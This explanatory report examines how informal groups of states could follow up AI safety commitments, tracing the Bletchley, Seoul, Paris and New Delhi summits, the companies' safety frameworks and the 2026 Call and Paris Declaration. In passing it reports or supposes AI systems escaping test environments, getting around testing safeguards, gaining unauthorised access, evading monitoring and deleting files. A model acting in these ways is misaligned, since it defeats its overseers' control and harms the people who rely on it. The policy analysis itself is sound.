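# Informal groups of states that follow up AI safety commitments

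## What is a contact group, and what does following up a commitment involve?

A contact group is a small set of states that choose one another to coordinate on a single issue. It has no founding treaty and no power over its members. Diplomats have used such groups since the late 1970s, mostly to manage wars, and the groups may now be useful in AI. Since 2023, governments and companies have made many public promises about the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), at a series of AI summits and in separate declarations. These promises are not legally binding. Following up a public promise means recording it, assigning it to someone, reporting on it, reviewing it and revising it.

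Two texts from the autumn of 2026 are examples of what a contact group might follow up. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), "the Call" for short. On 9 November France brought states and AI companies together in support of a declaration on AI safety and security, called the Paris Declaration here (it is separate from the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025). When Canada signed it, the technology-law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News, for *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that he had no objection to the content, but that the declaration would fail "if there are no people to do the follow-ups". He was referring to regulators. A contact group is weaker than a regulator, and how much of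 this work it could do depends on what such a group is.

### Contact groups and their neighbours

Five Western states (Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) formed the first contact group to negotiate Namibia's independence. Their plan became the basis of the settlement, as Whitfield (2010) recounts in *Working with Groups of Friends*, a handbook for mediators. In *A Contact Group for Ukraine?*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy counts more than twenty such groups formed since the turn of the century.

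Whitfield (2025), in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World*, distinguishes groups of friends, which support a mediator or a process, from contact groups, whose members lead the diplomacy themselves. In 1990, for example, the UN mediator Álvaro de Soto gathered Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela as friends to back his talks on El Salvador, and he compared his own part to that of "a very authoritarian conductor". Other groups of friends promote a general cause. The United Nations' page *Group of Friends* describes one for mediation that has 53 member states, with Finland and Türkiye as co-chairs.

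The names are a poor guide, though. In March 2011 France's president, Nicolas Sarkozy, convened a meeting on Libya and called it the "Friends of Libya". Ten days later a larger conference in London set up a "Contact Group" of more than thirty governments and organisations, and in September Sarkozy turned that group back into the Friends of Libya. Treaty negotiators also use "contact group" in an unrelated sense, to mean a side meeting, open to every party, that tries to settle one contentious point in the talks (see InforMEA's glossary entry *Contact group*). It is safer to ask who may join, who may decide, who pays and who keeps the records than to rely on the name. In the table below, the convener is the state that calls a group's meetings and drafts its papers, and a secretariat is a permanent staff that organises meetings and keeps the files. Practice varies a good deal within each row.

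| | Who may join | Who may decide | Who pays | Who keeps the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact group | States that put themselves forward and that the first members accept | The members together, with no legal duty to comply | Each state covers its own costs; the convener or host covers meetings | The convener, if anyone |
| Group of friends | States that want to back a UN official, a peace process or a cause | The official or mediator leads; the friends advise and lobby | Each state covers its own costs | The official's staff or the chairs |
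| G7-style club | A fixed list; the existing members control entry | Heads of government, by consensus | The host of the year | The host of the year, who then hands over |
| Treaty body | States that ratify the treaty come under it | Experts or state parties, within powers in the treaty | The parties or a parent organisation | A secretariat, often a parent organisation's |
| International organisation | States that ratify the charter and meet its entry terms | Members under fixed voting rules; staff on matters that members delegate | Members, through regular contributions | A permanent secretariat |

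The G7 is the body most similar to a contact group. It too has no treaty and no independent staff, but its membership is fixed and it covers subjects from trade to war, while a contact group has one subject and its membership can change with that subject. *Soft Pooling* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2024) distinguishes pooling from delegation, which scholars often treat as the same thing. Pooling is how states make decisions jointly, and delegation is authorising an international body to act for them. States in an informal group pool without delegating, so the group can agree on a reporting form but has no staff with authority to send it out and insist on an answer.

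Whitfield's handbook describes one more type of group relevant to AI, the monitoring group, which gets its mandate from the peace agreement itself. The agreement that the parties to the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo signed in late 2002 set up an international commission. Until the 2006 elections, the commission published regular communiqués pressing the Congolese parties to keep their commitments. The drafters of an AI declaration could likewise write a follow-up group into the text, whereas a group that forms afterwards has to persuade the signatories that it has a legitimate role in asking about their commitments.

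### The spectrum from informal to formal

The standard account of such groups is Vabulas and Snidal's *Organization without delegation* (2013), which studies informal intergovernmental organisations. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), gives a working definition of one as a group of states that meets regularly, has no independent secretariat, and has a shared expectation about its purpose instead of a binding agreement.

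The draft places such informal organisations, represented by the G20, in the middle of a scale of eleven arrangements that runs from informal to formal. The scale starts with no organisation at all, followed by unspoken norms, one-off understandings like the Plaza communiqué on exchange rates, consultations that aim at a formal agreement, and conference series such as the Earth Summit. The formal side begins with stand-alone treaties like the Convention Against Torture, followed by informal groups and then formal committees inside larger organisations, and treaty organisations with their own staff, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union, which can enforce rules centrally, comes last. Vabulas and Snidal warn that the order is loose, because a body can be formal in one respect and informal in another.

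The boundary that matters most for AI is the one between a conference series and an informal organisation. Vabulas and Snidal do not count a conference series as an organisation, because the people who attend are guests and not members. By that test the AI summits are a conference series, because each host decides whom to invite and attending one summit creates no obligation toward the next. Vabulas and Snidal say that conferences can become informal organisations as they acquire some structure. A contact group on AI commitments would be one way to make that change, since it would have members who expect to meet again on the same subject.

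States increasingly choose informal intergovernmental organisations, which fall in the middle of the scale. The number of these organisations has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has risen only from 320 to 340, according to Manulak and Snidal in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*.

### What states gain from informality, and what they lose

Informal groups can act quickly. In early August 2011, with financial markets falling, the G20 states held an unannounced conference call and published no agenda or minutes. A treaty organisation would have struggled to act so quickly or so quietly. Informal arrangements are also easier to negotiate, since nobody has to foresee every case and write a clause for it, and a government that changes its mind can stop attending. Governments can avoid a fight over ratification at home, which is how Vabulas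 and Snidal explain the Cartagena group. Its 27 countries wanted ambitious climate action but expected trouble in their legislatures over domestic carbon cuts.

Each of these conveniences has drawbacks, many of which make follow-up harder. A state whose conduct worries the others can leave easily. Without ratification, there is no public debate that might have led a parliament to take ownership of the promise and later ask what became of it. A call without minutes leaves no record to check. Whitfield found that some of the groups she studied had left no public trace, and for her 2025 report she interviewed about seventy-five current and former officials, in addition to more than 200 interviews for her earlier work.

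Vabulas and Snidal also argue that informal organisations work well where states mainly need to share information and agree on a common approach, but have no effective means of monitoring or punishing cheating where that is the main worry. AI safety commitments involve both problems. Governments may gain from agreeing on a single form for reporting incidents, but a government whose leading company has just had an embarrassing accident has a reason not to report it.

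### What "no central authority" means

Suppose twelve states and four AI companies meet one March and publish a one-sentence pledge: "We will share timely information about serious incidents involving frontier models." Incident reporting is a realistic choice. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute that surveyed and interviewed experts, found it among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because nobody has to hand over sensitive technical details.

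Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in one of the twelve states and does no damage. The states may disagree about whether this was a "serious incident", and nobody can settle the question, whereas WTO members can take a dispute over wording to a panel. Nobody can demand a report either, though a state that ratifies the Convention Against Torture must report regularly to a committee of experts. If the state keeps quiet and the others find out, no body can penalize it the way the EU's court can fine a member state. Here, "no central authority" means only that nobody has these three powers. The other eleven governments can still complain or stop sharing their own information, but each would be acting for itself, based on its own interpretation of the commitment.

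### Promises by states and promises by companies

The "we" in the invented sentence covers two different commitments. The states promise that their own officials will tell other officials what they know. The companies promise to tell governments in the first place, and the states only witness that promise.

Real texts vary in the same way. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, in a statement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted under the title *Great Britain* (2026). They committed to improving information-sharing and setting up regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and evaluation methods. Both governments can do this with their own staff, and either can ask the other about progress. In the Paris Declaration, companies made the weightiest promises. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut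 systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed but the United States government did not, so the government with the most direct legal authority over these two American companies is not among those that received their promises.

Much of the Call asks others to act, which does not commit them to doing so. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, urge governments to coordinate standards, and ask UN members to explore a new institution, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A follow-up group can fairly ask the signatories what they themselves have done about standards and the UN institution. But companies that never signed have made no promise, so the group's members would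 have to rely on persuasion, or on whatever their own national laws allow, to influence them.

### Six steps, and what happens when nobody owns them

Someone first has to record the commitment's exact words, its signatories, its date, and anything the negotiators agreed about what the words meant. News reports on the Paris Declaration differed even over who had joined. BetaKit counted six states and ten companies, with Japan not among them. Global News listed Japan among the first endorsers, and Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), put the number of participating companies at seven. The declaration stays open to new signatures, which may explain part of the gap. In the invented case, the host posts the sentence on its summit website and takes the site down a year later. By then, two of the twelve governments have changed hands, and the new ministers' staff are working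 from a press release that left out the word "serious".

Each signatory then has to name who must act. In a typical government, the foreign ministry negotiated the commitment, an AI institute understands the models and a cyber agency hears about incidents. Unless a convener asks for one office and one telephone number, each of the three can believe that another is handling the commitment. The problem is worst for joint projects. The Paris signatories said that they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments, but "the signatories" doesn't identify whom to contact about it.

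The pledge also needs a date, because a promise of "timely" information sets no deadline that a state could miss. For the invented pledge, a convener might propose that every state name its office by 1 June, join a trial exchange by 1 October, and from then on report real incidents within 72 hours. Libnanews reported that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Declaration had no timetable for implementation.

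With dates in place, the group can collect evidence. If by the following March the log holds three reports, all from the same two states, the other ten states' silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody checked, or that somebody checked and chose not to report. A nil return, a short form confirming that the office checked and found nothing, helps distinguish these cases and takes an afternoon to prepare. The problem is worse for the company half of the pledge, because without outside evaluators the only evidence is what the companies choose to disclose.

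A log on its own also puts candid states at a disadvantage, because the two that reported now look like the two with a problem. Peer review remedies this by having officials from the other governments read and question the returns. One of them may well point out that a nil return from a country with a large AI industry is more surprising than three reports from its neighbours. If nobody convenes that meeting, each government assesses only itself, and the two that reported will probably report less next year.

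The members then have to act on what the review finds. It may show, for example, that one state reports only incidents that cause damage, while another reports every escape from a test environment. The members can revise the pledge, define "serious", and extend the 72-hour deadline if no state met it. A state that will not answer at all is harder to deal with, because the members have few options. Officials can escalate the matter to ministers, ministers can raise it in public, and the other members can stop sharing their own reports with that state. If no one is responsible for acting on the review, the drafters of the next declaration repeat the old pledge, and all sixteen signatories announce it as a new commitment.

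## What happened to AI summit commitments between one summit and the next?

Three promises from the first two AI summits were specific enough to trace. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to back a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. A day later, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for when those risks become severe. The report has come out before every summit since, and more than half of the companies have published a framework of some kind, but governments have not produced the thresholds.

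### What the companies published, and who checked

The companies' pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was unusually precise for a summit text. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds beyond which it considered a model's risks intolerable and describe how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model. A company could change its approach if it told the public and explained why.

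Nobody had the job of collecting the frameworks. The companies agreed to share sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The British and South Korean governments had announced the pledge, but the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) did no more than "note" it in their declaration.

After the deadline passed, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Ten of the sixteen had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. The Midas Project also graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, broke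 down the tracker's results further in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used an easier test. Its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records whether a company has published a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, but does not grade the contents. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined the original sixteen signatories on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the frameworks were due, bringing the total to twenty. In an early version of METR's list, when xAI's framework was still a draft, eleven of the twenty had published. Ten of those were original signatories, which is consistent with the Midas Project's six full and four partial passes.

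METR put IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, so it lists eight defaulters where METR lists six. All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai) are on both lists.

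The number of developers with a published framework has barely changed since. Nvidia's framework brought it to twelve, the total METR gave in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve in September 2026.

Publishing a framework is also easier than doing what the Seoul text required. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These counts date from 2025, and Anthropic has since published five newer versions of its framework, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

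The wording makes it hard to do more than check for elements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though they allow that this may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have decades of practice. Their more serious finding for follow-up is that the commitments are so vague that an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept them.

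Companies have also been rewriting the frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. On a strict measure, these accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes, and the share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, while Anthropic has published a full marked-up copy with every revision from version 2.2 onward.

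A language model did the first round of coding for this study, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows, with no second human coder. The exact percentages may be somewhat off, but a three-to-one ratio is large enough that the overall finding could withstand many coding errors. The result is directly relevant to the Seoul pledge, because the companies had promised to be open about changes in their approach and explain them.

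### The thresholds that governments did not write

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including which capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the examples of a model helping someone to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The governments aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion ahead of the French summit.

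The announcement did not name anyone to draft the proposals. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said the UK would "continue to play the leading role on the global stage" in these conversations. On the same day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called an election, which their party lost six weeks later.

Before the Paris summit, French and Indian officials ran a working group that could have followed up earlier summit commitments. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations and met for seven months, according to the co-chairs' text in Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. But it aimed to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, of which safety frameworks were one part.

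According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, the summit's final statement covered market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" and "secure" were two of the seven adjectives it used to describe the AI that the signatories wanted. A year later, the New Delhi declaration set no threshold for frontier models. It did not mention frontier AI at all, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

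*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which appeared in January, confirms that nobody has published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind that the ministers had in mind. In the meantime each company has written its own, and the results are hard to compare. METR's collection of excerpts shows this for biological weapons:

- OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.
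- Anthropic asks whether it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- Google DeepMind asks whether it adds to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another, and competent evaluators could disagree about whether it had crossed any given one. The companies had agreed in Seoul that their thresholds should take input from their home governments and align with relevant international agreements. Thresholds set by governments would have been an obvious standard for them to align with.

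The lapse may have happened because thresholds are hard to write, a simpler explanation than politics. Phrases like "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because several companies published rough thresholds within nine months of Seoul. Governments with access to the same experts could also have published a rough draft and debated it in Paris.

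### The report that kept appearing

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, in leading a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied the secretariat, so British public money paid for the staff who continued the work between summits. Participating governments nominated experts to an advisory panel, while Bengio and the writers controlled the content.

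An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Ministers there resolved to support future editions and asked for the next one before the Paris summit. The first full report appeared in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, without a summit to prompt them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February, the month of the New Delhi summit. By then the summits had passed to three more host governments, two of which had little interest in making frontier risk the main subject. The report has also done some follow-up itself. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them during that year.

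Ministers endorsed the report and the threshold work in the same statement, which makes the two promises useful to compare. Both had a delivery date, but only the report had a named chair and a staff that did not change with the host.

Staffing does not explain the whole difference, however. The report reviews evidence and recommends no policies, so a government can welcome it without changing anything it does. A government that agrees to a threshold will come under pressure to act when one of its own companies crosses it. Good staff would have produced a draft on thresholds, but the governments might still have refused to adopt it.

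### Did the hosts drop the promises, or did governments change their minds?

The four summits differed in what they were about and in who was willing to sign.

| Summit | Hosts | Emphasis | Main text and signatories | Place of severe frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China | The main subject |
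| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign | Company pledge and promise on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Action: AI in the public interest, jobs, innovation | Statement by about 60 countries and organisations, with China, without the United States or the United Kingdom | One topic among many |
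| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Impact: adoption and inclusive growth | Declaration by more than 80 countries, with the United States and China | No mention of frontier AI |

The summits also grew. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 people at Bletchley, more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. A meeting of 100 people can review the previous year's commitments. That is harder at an event with 600,000 participants, which is closer to a trade fair and whose host has other measures of success.

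One explanation for the lapses is that each host was free to start again. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the host set the agenda and provided the secretariat. The officials who knew what the last summit had promised therefore usually worked for a different government. The sequence of hosts fits this explanation well. The United Kingdom co-chaired Seoul, and the Bletchley agenda survived. France took over without a British co-chair, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and added tracks on the future of work, innovation and culture. India co-chaired Paris and then hosted New Delhi, where the new agenda continued. Both times the agenda carried over, a government that had helped to run the previous summit also helped to run the next, though four summits are a small sample.

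The rival explanation is that the governments no longer wanted what they had promised, and that a different agenda would not have helped. The United States, the best example, signed the Seoul ministerial statement under President Biden. President Trump had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit began, and Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. In New Delhi the American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to the IAPS analysis. Most of the leading developers are American, so thresholds would have had little force without the United States, and no host could have obtained its agreement in February 2025.

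The dates still favour the first explanation for Paris. The UK government used the name "AI Action Summit" in its announcement of 22 May 2024, almost six months before the American election and while the British government that had started the series was still in office. France had the same president throughout. France and India, which ran the Paris summit, had both signed the promise to work on thresholds. Neither renounced it, but the summit they organised dealt with other things. The two explanations overlap, since a host's agenda reflects what its government wants. However, if the series had had a fixed agenda item on earlier promises, France would at least have had to say that the work on thresholds had stopped.

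The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's text for different reasons. Business Standard named them as the two big absentees and counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, while HCAMag counted 64 signatories. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In effect, they were complaining that the host had diluted the subject of the first summit. The American government wanted less international regulation and would have objected more to a stronger text on safety.

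China signed at Bletchley, declined to sign in Seoul and signed in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Governments appear to have judged each text separately.

The hosts' freedom to design each summit hurt the company pledge more plainly than it hurt the thresholds. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that one original purpose of the summits was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. The frameworks were due on the opening day of the Paris summit, which its hosts had designed for other purposes. At the next summit the companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover better testing in different languages and the sharing of anonymised data on how people use AI. IAPS called this a retreat from Seoul and noted that several signatories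 still owed the frameworks they had promised there. The new pledges are useful enough, but a company can meet all of them without saying anything about severe risks.

### The case for quick, loosely organised summits

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) defend the informal format in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They argue that regular summits without a formal structure gave governments and companies a schedule to work to, and that the presence of heads of state led companies to take safety more seriously and strengthened their internal safety teams. Six months after meeting at Bletchley, the governments had a pledge from companies, with a deadline at the following summit. Treaty negotiators would have had trouble agreeing on a definition of "frontier" in that time, and might never have persuaded American, Chinese, French and Emirati companies to sign the same document.

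The record of published frameworks supports this argument better than the compliance grades suggest. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had frameworks when the Seoul summit met, and twelve have them now. Some of the other nine would probably have published one anyway. But METR's early list already had eleven names, and more than half of all the announcements came in 2025, the year of the deadline, which is difficult to explain without the summit.

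Legislators then built on the result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office. A Californian law signed that September requires large developers to publish a framework, and to publish and justify any material change within thirty days. For companies under these rules, part of the voluntary promise made in Seoul is now a duty overseen by a regulator. Velasco and colleagues cite the EU code as an example of work that drew on the summits' commitments. A slower, more formal body might not have produced anything for legislators to use.

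Two things weaken the argument somewhat. First, Velasco and colleagues wrote most of their assessment before Paris, when the companies' deadline had not yet passed and the threshold work could still have produced something. They also acknowledged that the format relied heavily on the hosts and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the first ones did, so they recommended a small standing team. Second, speed helped governments make promises much more than it helped them keep them. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds just as quickly as the companies agreed to publish frameworks. But the sixteen companies were named on a public list, outside groups could check whether a framework existed, and legislators later wanted frameworks too. Nobody outside the summits could write the governments' thresholds for them, and inside the summits, work on thresholds depended on the next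 host's interest.

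## Which groups of states follow up AI safety commitments now?

In the autumn of 2026, several governments began to meet between AI summits. Finland and Norway gathered leaders in support of the Call, France brought states and companies together around the Paris Declaration, and the G7's digital ministers discussed AI safety online. A fourth group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), dates from 2024 and links governments' AI testing institutes. All four work on some part of follow-up, usually sharing information, but none has taken on checking whether commitments are kept.

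### Finland and Norway: the Call and the October meeting

The Call grew out of messages between heads of government. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recalled that Canada's Mark Carney took ten minutes to reply that his country would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September.

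Besides mandatory testing, common standards and a possible international institution, the signatories want companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call sets no capability thresholds of its own and creates no testing regime.

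The leaders' text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Stubb and Støre also cited an attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He also welcomed a new brief on loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI, and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel.

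Counts of the Call's signatories differ, mainly because people have counted different things. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the day of the launch, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names matches this, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one signatory, Ursula von der Leyen, leads the European Commission rather than a country. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or Finland was counted twice. DC News reported the 22 leaders as 22 states.

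The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that 21 countries signed at first and nine more soon afterwards. The total by 28 October was therefore 29 or 30, depending on whether the starting figure was 20 or 21. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting that Støre and Stubb hosted that day, but attending the meeting is not the same as signing the Call.

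Several large states were missing at the launch. Stanciuc named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The United Kingdom, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, so they do not seem to object to statements about frontier AI in general. They may have wanted different wording or a different host.

The Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reported on the October meeting and the joint statement its two hosts issued at the end. Støre described a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI's risks. Experts from interested states would then study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Not every participant was a national leader, as Romania sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu. According to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de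 securitate* (2026), Neculăescu offered to share Romanian expertise in "thematic groups", which suggests that some participants expect to divide the work by subject.

The expert work is the strongest sign that the Call could turn into a contact group, because it would give officials a reason to meet again on the same subject. It is also open only to interested states, so the hosts don't have to wait for all thirty. However, neither Romanian report names a chair or gives a date for the experts' first session or a deadline for results. The subject is also very broad, as it was for the French and Indian working group before the 2025 Paris summit.

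### Singapore's pilot on incident reports

The most concrete idea from the October meeting came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who described it in a social media post quoted by The Independent Singapore. Wong wanted interested countries to start with a pilot programme to develop and test secure ways of sharing information about AI incidents, including serious failures and near misses "even if no actual harm has occurred". The model is aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. The countries would find out what works and build some confidence in one another before attempting a wider framework.

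Including near misses would let officials report a harmless escape, like the invented one in the first section, without first agreeing that it was "serious". They would still need to agree on what counts as a near miss. A near miss between two aircraft depends on how close they came, but there is no such measure for an AI agent that tries to obtain a password and fails.

Wong also wants lessons from governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models. This would help a group without the United States, because every participating country has ministries, banks and hospitals that use American companies' models. However, these organisations see less of a model than its developer does. A hospital can report that an agent deleted patient files, but it cannot know whether the same model tried to avoid monitoring during training.

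Wong's post left open who would receive the reports, who could read them, and whether to name the company whose model was involved. A pilot would be a sensible way to try out answers, and it would need only three or four willing states. It would show less about whether reluctant states would report, because they are unlikely to volunteer.

### What Norway has done since

Norway has also been working with the United Kingdom. On 12 November the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, met Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, and they agreed on the text in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share best practices on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The ministers will also look for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives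 to support each other in international bodies.

Most of this is a promise to "explore", and the statement also covers defence and computing infrastructure. But it names a ministry in each country to coordinate the work, so officials will know whom to ask in a year what came of it.

The partnership fits what Støre said he wanted in September. According to DC News, he hoped that the G7 and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 would take up the Call's subject, because both have a more concentrated approach than the UN. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency. If the G20 takes up the subject, the Call will reach more powerful governments, but someone will still have to track what the Call's signatories have done.

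### France and the Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting of 9 November at the Élysée Palace, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, in person or by video. They included the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

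The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from 10 November, lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color reports that the leaders of the same nine governments took part in the meeting, so nine is a better figure for that date than the six in the first reports. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but notes that its list "is being updated".

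The number of companies is less certain. Canada lists ten and the Netherlands lists nine, leaving out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Dutch page also leaves out four civil society bodies on the Canadian list, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, so the later list does not just add names to the earlier one. Libnanews's figure of seven companies appears to be the number that sent executives to the meeting, which ABC Color also gives as seven.

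The governments published slightly different texts. In the French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch version, the participants agree on the urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification. It may be an earlier draft, and no specific commitment depends on the word. But a follow-up group would most want to question the signatories about verification, and a Canadian official could truthfully answer that Canada's copy does not include it.

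### What the Paris signatories promised

The declaration has three main commitments. One is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results.

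Another covers who is responsible for what. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will set up ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for stripping the safeguards out of a model whose weights are public. Governments recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

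The remaining commitment is to share information and give early warning. Signatories see value in classifying incidents consistently and in promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI, and precursors of serious harm. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns without retaliation.

Developers "commit" to shutdown mechanisms with few qualifications, but their promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allowed no more outside testing than it does today could plausibly claim to have kept its word.

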